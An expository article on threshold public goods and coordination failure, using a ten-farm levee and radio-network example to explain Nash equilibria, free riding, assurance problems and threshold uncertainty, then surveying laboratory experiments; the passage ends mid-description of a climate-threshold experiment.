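# Threshold Public Goods and Coordination Failure: Why Benefits That Need Many Adopters Are Hard to Reach

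## Benefits that appear only when enough people join

A threshold public good is a benefit that appears only if contributions reach a fixed minimum, and that everyone then enjoys, including people who contributed nothing. A flood wall is a standard example because it keeps out no water until it is finished, and then protects every house behind it. Economists also call such goods step-level, discrete or provision-point goods. Some other benefits, such as those of a telephone network or a technical standard, also need a minimum number of participants but go only to those participants. Groups often fail to obtain either kind of benefit, even when all members know that everyone would gain.

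The usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A group can get stuck in a bad outcome because no member can improve it alone, even though all of them would be better off if they acted together. Economists call this coordination failure. It can happen among people who have no wish to exploit one another, though in some groups members are also tempted to let others contribute in their place.

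### A levee and a radio network

Ten farms on a flood plain can build a levee. Contributing costs a farm 2, with no refund if the project fails. If at least six farms contribute, the levee is built and each of the ten gains 10, whether or not it contributed. The same farms can also set up a radio network. Joining costs 2, again with no refund. If at least six join, each farm on the network gains 10 and the others gain nothing.

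Both projects are games in the technical sense. Each player has a set of choices, and every combination of choices gives each player a payoff, which here is the benefit minus the cost. The farms choose at the same time, without seeing what the others do. Each farm's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the other nine pay.

| Others who pay | Levee: contribute | Levee: stay out | Radio: join | Radio: stay out |
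|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| exactly 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 8 | **10** | 8 | **0** |

The two games differ only in the pair of figures in bold.

If nobody else pays, a farm that pays loses 2 and gets nothing in return, so no farm pays. "Nobody joins" is therefore a Nash equilibrium of both games, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily a good outcome. At this one, every farm has 0. If six farms paid for the levee, those six would have 8 each and the other four would have 10 each. All ten would gain, which makes the change a Pareto improvement (somebody gains and nobody loses), but no farm has a reason to pay first.

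Each game also has at least one better equilibrium. In the radio game, all ten farms join the network. A farm that left would drop from 8 to 0, and once six have joined, any farm still outside gains 8 by joining. In the levee game, exactly six farms contribute. Each of the six is pivotal, since the levee fails if that farm withdraws, and each of the other four would lose 2 by contributing. Ten contributors would not be stable, because any one of them could keep its 2 and still have the levee. There are 210 ways to choose six farms out of ten, so the levee game has 210 of these equilibria, and every farm prefers those in which it doesn't contribute.

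So the levee creates an incentive for free riding, which is not contributing in the expectation of enjoying what others supply, and the radio does not. With the levee, the ten farms have a total of 88 if six contribute but only 80 if all ten do, because the four extra contributions add no benefit. With the radio, six members earn a total of 48 and ten earn 80, so full participation is the best outcome.

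Both games involve what economists call an externality, an effect of one person's choice on somebody else. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) defines the term broadly, so that an externality is present when one person cares about another's choice or when that choice affects their own. The sixth contributor to the levee gains 8 and brings 10 to each of nine other farms. The sixth member of the radio network brings 10 to each of the other five members. In this simple version, a seventh member brings the others nothing and joins only for its own benefit.

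The levee is also a public good, which means that nobody can be kept from benefiting and one person's use doesn't reduce the benefit to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces these two conditions to the economist Paul Samuelson and adds that exclusion often depends on technology and expense. The radio network meets the second condition but not the first, because people on a farm without a set hear nothing. It is an adoption game, in which only those who join benefit, and only if enough join.

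The rules for a project like the levee vary between papers. In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), players recover their contributions if the total falls short, and any surplus improves the quality of the good. In the two-person recycling game of *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), effort beyond the threshold is wasted, as it is on the farms. The pair had to recycle 84 items together. If both put everything in the black bin, each earned €14.20, and this was an equilibrium. The highest possible payoff, €26.40, went to a participant who recycled 28 items while the partner recycled the other 56. Even with two players, the pair could miss the threshold, or one person could end up doing most of the recycling.

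In both farm games, a farmer can have good reason to take part without being certain what the neighbours will do. Joining the radio network is worthwhile on average if the chance that at least five others join is above one in five, because a one-in-five chance of a benefit of 10 equals the cost of 2. For the levee, the relevant chance is that *exactly* five others contribute, which is a much narrower condition in a group of ten.

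### How the prisoner's dilemma differs

Many discussions of collective action assume a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a third project on the same flood plain lets each farm spray its ditches against mosquitoes at a cost of 2. Every farm that sprays adds 1 to the benefit of each of the ten farms, however many others spray, so there is no threshold.

| Others who spray | Spray | Do not spray |
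|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |

A farm that sprays pays 2 and gets 1 back, so spraying always leaves it 1 worse off than not spraying. Not spraying is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium is for no farm to spray. Each farm then ends up with 0, although each would have 8 if all ten sprayed.

Schelling defined the many-person version roughly as a situation in which everyone has the same dominant choice, everyone is better off the more others forgo it, and some minimum number of people would gain by forgoing it together even if the rest did not. For the mosquito-ridden farms, that number is three, because three farms that spray earn 1 each, while two would only break even. The members of such a coalition profit, but they may resent the free riders, who profit more, and each member would do better still by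 quitting.

With a threshold, not paying is no longer the dominant strategy. In the middle row of the first table, where exactly five others pay, even a purely selfish farm that knows it is pivotal does better by paying, for the levee as well as for the radio. A sensible farm's choice now depends on what it expects the others to do, so selfishness alone no longer determines the outcome. When more than five others pay, the levee does come to resemble the prisoner's dilemma. *Preplay Losing Contracts* defines a public goods game so that, once contributions are sure to exceed the minimum, the players still choosing are in a prisoner's dilemma. That requires the extra contributions to be useful. On the flood plain a seventh contribution helps nobody, so the four farms that don't pay are free riding without doing any further damage.

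In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009) uses a rowing boat to show how a small change in circumstances can turn one game into another. Two men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner awaits them across the lake. Each will row whatever the other does, so cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, so rowing makes sense only if the other rows too. If they return to the first boat but no dinner awaits them, each would rather sit still while the other works, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

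Repeating a game can also change its incentives. Consider a two-person prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the victim gets 1. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, supposed that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects. Over the whole run, two conditional cooperators can expect to earn 7.5 each, while a constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator can expect 7, so cooperation is stable. But defection is stable too, because two constant defectors can expect 5 each, while a conditional cooperator who meets one can expect 4. Repetition removes the temptation to exploit a conditional cooperator, but players may still defect if they don't trust each other to cooperate.

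### From Rousseau's deer to Schelling

The stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, one safe and one better, takes its name from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). In Rousseau's account, early humans understood that to catch a deer, each man had to keep to his post. But if a hare came within one man's reach, he chased it "without scruple" and did not much mind that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau thought men did this because people at that stage gave no thought to the future.

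Game theorists kept the example of the stag and the hare, but they attribute the failure to cooperate to uncertainty about the other hunter rather than to short-sightedness. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from hunting stag, so he hunts hare. Hunting stag is the better choice only if he is more than 75% sure the other will do the same.

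David Hume gives a similar example in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He says two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot. Skyrms reads the passage as a stag hunt with many hunters, in which everyone must take part and the problem of trust multiplies. The longer quotation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports a second reading, because Hume goes on to say that each of the thousand looks for a pretext to lay the whole burden on the others. A man would do that only if he thought the others could manage without him. So while the two neighbours are in a stag hunt, the thousand are much closer to the farms with the levee.

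The free-riding side of the problem dominated the modern literature after the economist Mancur Olson published *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Social scientists had commonly assumed that people with a shared interest would act on it. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not do so unless somebody coerces them or rewards contributors separately. He compared them to firms in a competitive industry, which would all like a higher price but will not cut their own output to get it, because one firm's cut would have no visible effect on the price. His most telling evidence was that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes, even with the help of patriotism. He rejected the objection that members would pay for fear of setting a bad example, because nobody in a large organisation notices one missing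 subscription. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Olson's argument relies on each contribution being too small to notice. Where there is a threshold, one contribution may determine whether the group gets the benefit, although the person making it seldom knows that in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article deliberately leaves such cases aside. Olson made an exception for small groups, where he expected some voluntary action, though usually too little.

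Two years later the economist Amartya Sen separated the two problems in an argument about how much a society ought to save. Sen (1967), *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, calls them the "isolation paradox" and the "assurance problem". Hammond (2008), *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that the isolation paradox is the prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the assurance problem, cooperating is a player's best choice if all the others cooperate but not otherwise, so universal cooperation and universal refusal are both equilibria. Cooperation can fail because the players lack confidence in one another. *Co-ordinated contributions*, a text from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), notes that each player may know that the other prefers joint cooperation and still doubt what the other will do.

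Sen's assurance problem is the extreme case of both farm projects. If *n* is the size of the group and *k* is the threshold, then *n* is 10 and *k* is 6 for these projects. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, point out that a threshold public good becomes an assurance problem when *k* equals *n*. If the levee needed all ten farms, no farm could free-ride, because the levee would not exist unless every farm paid. The payoff table would lose its bottom row, which is the only place the levee and the radio differ. However, any one farm could then block the project.

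Thomas Schelling set out the general form of the problem in the 1970s. His 1973 article covers either-or choices in which payoffs depend only on how many people choose each way, and includes a diagram that suits adoption games especially well. His 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, made hockey players' reluctance to wear helmets the best-known example in the field. Schelling thought the prisoner's dilemma had received too much attention. He saw the general problem as any situation in which people left to themselves settle on an outcome they could jointly improve. He divided such situations by what the improvement requires. Some better outcomes last without enforcement once people expect them, so the difficulty is reaching them. Others need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

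### Where commitment comes in

The radio network sustains itself without enforcement, but mosquito spraying needs it. The levee is harder to classify. An arrangement with six contributors is stable once everyone knows which six farms will contribute, but each of the ten farms would rather be one of the four that don't.

This matters for commitment, the remedy that people most often propose. To commit is to take a step now that removes or penalizes a later option, so that others can rely on it. If five farms bind themselves to join the radio network, every other farm earns 8 by joining and 0 by staying out, whatever the rest do, so the others join without further pressure. If five farms bind themselves to pay for the levee, the project still needs a sixth, and each of the remaining five would rather another farm paid. Farms can also use commitment to avoid paying. If four farms convincingly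 rule out contributing to the levee, the other six must either bear the whole cost or go without it. No farm could gain by ruling out joining the radio network. A neighbour's binding promise to spray for mosquitoes gives nobody else a reason to spray, unless the promise depends on their spraying too.

Some farms would hold back even if they knew what their neighbours were going to do. One may value the radio at less than the 2 it costs. Another may doubt that the levee would survive a serious flood, or may have to bear a cost whose benefits go mostly to land downstream. For any benefit that needs many adopters, the practical question is therefore which obstacles commitment would remove.

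## When contributors pay and everyone benefits

The levee is a small case of the game that Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984). Each of *n* people either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't, and the group needs at least *k* contributions. In the basic version, contributors lose what they paid if the group falls short. The cost of contributing, as a share of the benefit, is *c*. For the levee, *n* is 10, *k* is 6 and *c* is 0.2, since a farm pays 2 towards a benefit of 10. The players are all alike and know these numbers, so they can be unsure only about what the others will do.

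### Nobody, or exactly enough

In a pure equilibrium, each player makes a definite choice instead of leaving it to chance. When the threshold *k* is more than one, the game has only two kinds of pure equilibria: nobody contributes, or exactly *k* people do. With any other number of contributors, each of them would do better by withdrawing. This was more hopeful than what economists had concluded about public goods that come in any quantity, where voluntary giving normally falls short. Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi (1998) call the result startling in *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information*.

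Too few people may still volunteer, and the group still has to settle who will contribute. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, illustrate both difficulties with an email from a boss who needs exactly two members of staff to serve as union representatives. All the staff want to have representatives, but an employee who expects no other volunteers has no reason to reply, and neither does one who expects two. The office may therefore end up with no representatives. Even if the staff are confident that two people will volunteer, they have to settle which two, and everyone would prefer it to be someone else. The farms share this second difficulty, since nothing in the game makes any of them the obvious contributor.

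Dufwenberg and Patel found that reciprocity, the wish to be kind to people who are kind to you, does not solve the problem by itself. Once two colleagues have volunteered, a third volunteer does nothing for them, so even a grateful colleague has no reason to join. The result can change if volunteers share the work. Suppose the office has three employees, two of whom are close friends. If one friend and the outsider volunteer, the other friend joins to lighten the first one's load, and the outsider can then drop out. If nobody loses anything when too few people volunteer, there is only one outcome in which everyone would lose by changing their choice, and in it the two friends volunteer. This requires a strong friendship that everybody in the office knows about.

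### Wasted and unnecessary contributions

A farm deciding whether to pay for the levee faces one of three situations, which McBride (2010) calls lost cause, pivotal and redundant in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*. The cause is lost if four or fewer others contribute, the farm is pivotal if exactly five do, and its payment is redundant if six or more do. Contributing is worthwhile only if the farm's chance of being pivotal exceeds *c*, which is one in five for the levee.

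A farm can therefore hold back because it fears its money will be wasted or because it hopes others will contribute enough. A farm that cares only about its average payoff gives these reasons equal weight, since contributing leaves it 2 worse off than staying out whether the project fails anyway or would have succeeded without its money. A cautious farm worries more about waste, because a failed project leaves it with less than it started with, while an unnecessary payment still leaves it with 8. McBride (2004) notes in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* that risk aversion therefore strengthens the fear of waste and weakens the temptation to free-ride. A promise to refund contributions if the project fails addresses only the fear of waste.

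### When nobody knows who will pay

Suppose the farms have no way of settling which six will contribute. The natural outcomes to look for are then symmetric equilibria, in which every farm contributes with the same probability, *p*. The farmers need not toss coins. The probability may simply describe how unsure they are about one another, or it may be the proportion of contributors in a large population from which groups form at random. A farm will leave its choice open only if contributing and staying out are equally good on average, so its chance of being pivotal must equal *c*:

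C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k) = c

The first term is the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 contributors from the other *n* − 1 players. The rest is the probability that those particular players contribute and the remaining ones don't. For the levee, the condition becomes

126 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁴ = 0.2

The left-hand side is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, since a farm can't be pivotal if none of its neighbours contribute or if all of them do. It peaks at about 0.26, when *p* is 5/9. A cost of 0.2 is below the peak, so the equation has two solutions, one below *p* = 5/9 and one above.

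| | *p* = 0.435 | *p* = 0.672 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a farm's contribution would be wasted | 66% | 14% |
| Chance that it would be pivotal | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it would be unnecessary | 14% | 66% |
| Chance that the farms build the levee | 23% | 80% |
| Average payoff per farm | 1.4 | 6.6 |

A farm is pivotal equally often in both columns. At the lower contribution rate, the project usually falls short with or without the farm's contribution, and at the higher rate, it usually has more contributors than it needs.

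Of the two rates, only the higher is stable. If farms contributed slightly more often than 67.2% of the time, each would be pivotal less often, contributing would no longer be worth its cost, and the rate would fall back. At 43.5%, a small increase makes each farm more likely to be pivotal, which encourages further contributions until the rate reaches 67.2%. A small decrease discourages contributions until there are none, which is the other stable symmetric equilibrium. The 43.5% rate therefore divides the starting points that lead to a levee from those that don't.

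Even at the better stable equilibrium, the farms do worse than they would if they agreed on who pays. They fail to build the levee one time in five, and 57% of the time more than six of them pay for it. Their combined payoff averages about 66, compared with 88 when exactly six contribute.

This kind of cooperation is impossible once the cost exceeds about 2.6. At a cost of 3, for example, a farm would need at least a 30% chance of being pivotal to contribute, and no value of *p* makes the chance that high, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. The levee is still well worth building, since six farms that knew they were the six contributors would each pay 3 and gain 10. At costs between about 2.6 and 10, the farms can sustain the levee only if they find some way to distinguish contributors from non-contributors.

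### Larger groups

Nöldeke and Peña proved a version of Olson's claim about large groups for the threshold game. If *k* stays fixed while the group grows, then in the best symmetric equilibrium each member contributes less often, the group succeeds less often and the average member is worse off. A larger group has more potential contributors, but each relies more on the others, and this second effect is stronger. One of Nöldeke and Peña's examples has the same threshold and cost as the levee, and in it cooperation vanishes once the group has more than 22 members.

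| Farms (six needed, cost 2) | Chance that each contributes | Chance that they build the levee | Average payoff per farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 80% | 6.6 |
| 15 | 41% | 63% | 5.5 |
| 22 | 25% | 47% | 4.2 |
| 23 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The collapse at the end is abrupt. With 22 farms the levee still has nearly an even chance, and one more farm removes it.

If contributing is cheap enough, cooperation survives in groups of any size. Suppose each contributor to the levee paid only 1. Ten farms would build it about 94% of the time, and as more farms joined, that figure would fall towards 79% but no further. With very many farms, any particular farm would hardly ever contribute, but on average nearly eight would.

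In these examples, newcomers share the levee without making it harder to build, but a bigger group often needs a bigger project. As Nöldeke and Peña recall, Palfrey and Rosenthal concluded that if the threshold grows in proportion to the group, only the pure equilibria survive in large groups, however low the cost. This can happen even in a fairly small group. If 20 farms need 12 contributors, a farm's chance of being pivotal peaks at about 0.18, so a cost of 2 is already too high. If 100 farms need 60 contributors, contributing is worthwhile only if it costs a farm at most about 8% of the benefit.

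All these results apply to groups whose members cannot take different roles. Nöldeke and Peña acknowledge that people who interact repeatedly can respond to one another's past actions, so a large village with an established rota could do better than a small group of strangers. Nöldeke and Peña also assume that everyone has the same costs and benefits and knows it, and note that group size can have quite different effects when people don't know one another's.

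### One volunteer, or everyone

If a single contribution is enough, the game becomes the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann popularised in 1985. Suppose one farm must ring the water authority before a flood, at a cost of 2, and the call is worth 10 to every farm. Everyone staying silent is no longer an equilibrium, because a farm that expected its neighbours to stay silent would ring. But each farm may leave the call to the others. In the symmetric equilibrium, where every farm rings with the same probability, nobody rings 4% of the time in a group of two, 17% in a group of ten, and close to 20% in very large groups. Each farm's average payoff is 8 whatever the size of the group, the same as it gets by ringing.

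The volunteer's dilemma can also arise while the levee is being built. If five of the ten farms bind themselves to contribute, only one more contributor is needed from the other five. In the symmetric equilibrium among those five, at least one contributes 87% of the time, so the levee is somewhat more likely to be built than before. But the farms that bound themselves average 6.7 each, hardly more than the 6.6 they could expect if they hadn't, while the other five average 8.

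A levee that needed all ten farms would create the opposite problem, Sen's assurance problem, where a farm's only reason not to contribute is the fear that its contribution will be wasted. If contributing costs 2 and the farms decide independently, a farm should contribute only if it thinks each of its nine neighbours is more than about 84% likely to do so. If the project needed all of 100 farms, that threshold would rise to about 98%.

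### Contributions of any size

So far, each farm has paid a fixed sum or nothing. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) let people give any amount. In their example, a collector buys a streetlight if the contributions cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. Everyone knows the cost and how much the light is worth to each neighbour.

Two neighbours each value a light at 0.6, and the light costs 1. Any pair of contributions that adds up to exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, is an equilibrium, because the neighbours would lose the light if either gave less. But it is also an equilibrium, and a bad one, for both to give nothing, since either would have to pay 1 alone for something worth 0.6 to them. The same is true whenever neither gives more than 0.4, because either neighbour would have to pay at least 0.6 in total to fill the gap.

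Bagnoli and Lipman excluded the bad equilibria by imposing two further conditions. First, the neighbours must avoid dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Offering more than 0.6 is dominated because a neighbour who does so risks buying the light at a loss. Second, each neighbour's offer must remain the best one when there is a tiny chance that the other makes a mistake, which game theorists call trembling-hand perfection.

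If one neighbour never offers more than 0.6, the other can't get a light by offering less than 0.4. Offering a little more than 0.4 might succeed if the first neighbour is generous, and the refund means it costs nothing if it fails. So both offer more than 0.4, and any remaining gap is small enough for either of them to close at a profit. The argument fails without the ban on dominated strategies, because a neighbour could then sensibly offer nothing if the other's most likely mistake were to pay for the whole light.

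Under these conditions, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in the core, the set of outcomes that no group of neighbours could improve on for its own members by acting separately. The neighbours buy the light whenever its total value to them exceeds its cost, and nobody pays more than it is worth to them. The theorem does not determine how they divide the cost. Contributions of 0.45 and 0.55 are an equilibrium, and so is an equal split, so the farms that disagreed about who should pay can still disagree about each one's share. In *Voluntary provision of public goods* (1992), Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee used experiments to test whether people actually reason their way out of the bad equilibria.

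The result also relies on the light being all or nothing. Suppose the neighbours could have two lights. Each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7, and the collector can buy one light for 1 or two for 2.3. The second is worth having, because it adds 1.4 to their combined benefit but only 1.3 to the cost. But to raise 2.3, at least one neighbour must give more than 1. That neighbour would do better by giving 1 less, because they would lose only the second light, which they value at 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman could restore efficiency only by having the collector raise money in successive rounds and by adopting an even stricter test of which equilibria are reasonable.

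### When the cost is uncertain

Bagnoli and Lipman recognised that complete information was a strong assumption, but thought that small departures from it would do little harm in the case of a single light. However, Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, concluded that uncertainty about the good's cost often makes every equilibrium supply too little. Enough uncertainty always has this effect, and for some distributions of the cost, even the slightest uncertainty does.

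Suppose the two neighbours know only that the light will cost between 0.95 and 1.05, with every cost in that range equally likely. The light is worth 1.2 to them together, so they should buy it at any price in that range. In their best equilibrium, each offers about 0.517, which is enough only five times in six. When they knew the cost, a neighbour who gave slightly less was certain to lose the light. Now, giving slightly less saves money and only slightly reduces the chance of getting it. That neighbour keeps the whole saving, but the reduced chance hurts both of them.

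Wider uncertainty can do much more damage. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, studied a case in which the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to some high figure, and people know only their own valuations. Each person's best contribution is then half the difference between their valuation and the total they expect from the others, or nothing if that is negative. There is only one equilibrium, so the group can't get stuck in the wrong one. But it is inefficient for any number of people and any distribution of valuations, because another scheme could do better without knowing anyone's valuation in advance. If ten people each value a light at 1 and it may cost anything from 0 to 10, each gives one eleventh. Together they raise less than the light is worth to any one of them, and they get it one time in eleven.

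Even when everyone knows what a good costs, people may fail to buy one that is worth the cost because they don't know how much others value it. Menezes and colleagues found an equilibrium for two people whose valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the good costs 1, it is worth buying half the time, but in this equilibrium they buy it only about 22% of the time. Each offers less than the good is worth to them, hoping the other will pay more.

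Uncertainty about the threshold is less consistently harmful when people must give a fixed amount or nothing. McBride considers a group of five with a contribution cost of 0.3. If the threshold is certain to be three, three people contribute in the better equilibrium. If it is equally likely to be two, three or four, four people contribute, because each has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, and the group is sure to succeed. If it is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each person's chance of being pivotal falls to one in five, and nobody contributes. At a cost of 0.15, a one-in-five chance is enough to justify contributing, so all five do. The group can't get stuck at zero contributions, because a lone contributor would have a one-in-five chance of supplying the good.

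## What groups do in threshold contribution experiments

The theory allows several stable outcomes for a group like the ten farms but doesn't predict which one real people will reach. Researchers have studied this in laboratories since the late 1970s, usually with small groups of students playing for money. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports an early experiment with rules much like those of the levee.

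Groups that could talk before deciding worked out how many contributors they needed and named them. All of these groups obtained the good with hardly any waste. Groups that couldn't talk fell short 35% of the time, and slightly more than half of those that succeeded had too many contributors. Fewer than a third of the silent groups therefore hit the exact number. They behaved less like a group at a pure equilibrium than like the farms that each contribute with some probability. Those farms miss the threshold one time in five and often overshoot it.

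Van de Kragt and colleagues suggested that naming contributors works because each named person's contribution is critical, and they all know it. Contributing still isn't a dominant strategy, since a named contributor who expects another to back out would do better to keep the money. But each can reasonably expect the others, who are in the same position, to behave reasonably, though a larger group is more likely to include someone who won't. Naming contributors also reduced the risk people felt they were taking and the conflict over what they ought to do.

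### Larger rewards

Experimenters compare threshold games by their step return, which is the total value of the good to the group divided by the contributions needed to get it. The levee is worth 100 to the ten farms and needs contributions of 12, so its step return is about 8.3. A step return above 1 means the good is worth more than the contributions it needs.

*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) cites a review by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks (2000) in which success rates ranged from 10% to 82%. Groups tended to do better with a higher step return, refunds and communication, although the evidence on communication came from only two treatments, both run by van de Kragt and colleagues. Croson and Marks also ran an experiment with low, medium and high step returns, and people contributed more when the return was higher.

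The step return doesn't fully determine what a group will do. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) gave each member of a ten-person group 10 tokens per round, to keep or contribute in any amount. In one set of sessions, each member received a reward if the group contributed at least 50 tokens; if the group contributed less, members lost what they had put in. Most groups played 25 rounds.

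| Reward per person | Step return | Rounds in which each group succeeded | Each group's average total in its last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 2, 1, 6 | 33, 10, 32 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 (of 14), 9, 1 | 35, 48, 7 |
| 30 | 6 | 1, 11 | 6, 51 |
| 40 | 8 | 9, 15 | 49, 51 |

At the lowest reward, both groups started with some contributions and ended with almost none. At the highest, both stayed close to 50. At intermediate rewards, groups playing under identical rules ended with very different contribution levels. With a reward of 30, for example, one group nearly stopped contributing while another settled around the threshold. Two or three groups per reward are too few to give reliable success rates, but the results show that the same incentives can lead to either outcome.

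Even groups whose contributions settled near the threshold often missed it. In its final round, the more successful of the two groups playing for 30 contributed 49.5 tokens, half a token short of the threshold. Its members lost those tokens and missed out on a return of 300.

The other groups may have given up because of free riding or because they feared wasting their money. With a money-back guarantee, a group that played for the lowest reward still averaged 49 tokens in its last five rounds. This is only one group, but its result suggests that fear of waste was a major reason the others gave up.

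Cadsby and Maynes also found that people contributed more, and groups succeeded more often, when members could give any amount than when they had to give all 10 tokens or nothing. If members can give any amount, the obvious way for a group to reach 50 tokens is for everyone to give 5. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the group must settle which five people pay, just as the farms must settle which six do. The levee would also be easier to fund if each farm could pay 1.2. Alberti and Cartwright (2016), in *Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods*, conclude that groups seem to do badly because they can't coordinate on how to share the cost.

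### Deciding how much to buy

Groups have a harder task when they must also decide how much of a good to buy. Bagnoli and colleagues tested the version of Bagnoli and Lipman's scheme in which a collector raises money for one unit at a time. Groups of five could buy up to four units at 50 tokens each. Each member had 55 tokens, and the units were worth 100, 90, 80 and 50 tokens to the group as a whole. Buying three units was therefore efficient, and buying the fourth would have added no net benefit. If contributions for a unit fell short, the members got that money back and the round ended.

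Groups bought the third unit in 38 of 79 cases when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, and in 50 of 90 cases when groups stayed together for 15 rounds. In an earlier experiment with a single unit, all seven five-person groups obtained the good.

No player offered more for a unit than it was worth to them, and average contributions were close to the cost. But in the reshuffled groups, contributions for a unit came to exactly 50 tokens in only 5 of 237 observations, and seven groups missed the third unit by a token or less. In one of the groups that stayed together, a member began contributing almost as much for the first unit as it was worth to them, and nothing for the second. The others never adjusted, and the group obtained the second unit in only one of the remaining rounds.

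### Adding a threshold to an ordinary public good

Some public goods have no natural threshold, but an organiser can create one. For example, a charity raising money for a community library could refuse to open one below a certain size. In theory, nobody should contribute without a threshold, and adding one keeps that equilibrium but also creates better ones.

Rauchdobler and colleagues tested the idea with groups of three, in which each person had 20 points. Every point contributed gave each member half a point, so the contributor lost half a point while the group gained half a point overall. With a threshold, the group received these benefits only if its total contributions reached it, and contributions above the threshold still produced benefits. Each person made one decision for each threshold, without talking to the others or seeing any results. The table shows the outcomes when people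 got no refund.

| Threshold | Average contribution per person | Groups that reached the threshold | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | not applicable | 23.2 |
| 21 | 8.3 | 75% | 23.0 |
| 39 | 12.4 | 58% | 20.3 |
| 57 | 14.5 | 17% | 7.9 |

Thresholds raised contributions but not payoffs. With the highest threshold, people contributed more than twice as much as they did with no threshold, but earned about a third as much. They would have had 20 points each if nobody had contributed. A full refund prevented these losses, but average payoffs then stayed at about 25 points whatever the threshold.

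Free riding doesn't explain these failures well. Rauchdobler and colleagues asked participants how much they expected the others to contribute, then calculated each participant's own best contribution given that expectation. More than half gave more than this amount, and only a few gave less. On average, participants also overestimated the other two members' combined contribution by about 2 points.

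Letting the group vote on the threshold didn't solve the problem either. For each additional member who voted for a threshold, people expected the others to give 4.5 points more in total but gave only 1.8 points more themselves. Groups that chose their threshold earned no more than groups that had no choice. The experiment was a harder test than real fundraising, where fundraisers can announce how much they have raised so far and donors can talk to one another.

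### Avoiding a shared loss

A group may also need to reach a threshold to prevent a loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied this problem in 2008 with a game about climate change. Six players started with €40 each and had ten rounds to raise €120 together. In each round, a player could give €0, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they hadn't given. If it missed, they lost their contributions and had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing the rest of their money too. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* later used this game as a baseline.

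If each player contributes an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps the remaining €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player risks losing the full €40 and keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target is therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. At 50% the two choices are worth the same on average, and at 10% it is sensible for a group to give nothing.

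Most groups in the experiment missed the target, but only the failures at 90% risk are clear cases of coordination failure. About half of the groups facing that risk succeeded. Players could see what the others had given in the previous round, and they gave more when the risk was higher. Yet, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their members paid for nearly all of the protection without getting any.

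### When the threshold is unknown

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) compared groups that knew the threshold with groups that knew only its range. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) report in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* that these groups succeeded about 80% of the time with a known threshold and at most 10% of the time with an uncertain one. Average group contributions fell from about 151 tokens to 77 when the threshold was uncertain.

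Carlsson and colleagues ran a similar game. Each of ten players had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €0.50 each. Every token contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed its threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was either 150 tokens or a number drawn at random, with equal probability, from 140 to 160 or from 100 to 200.

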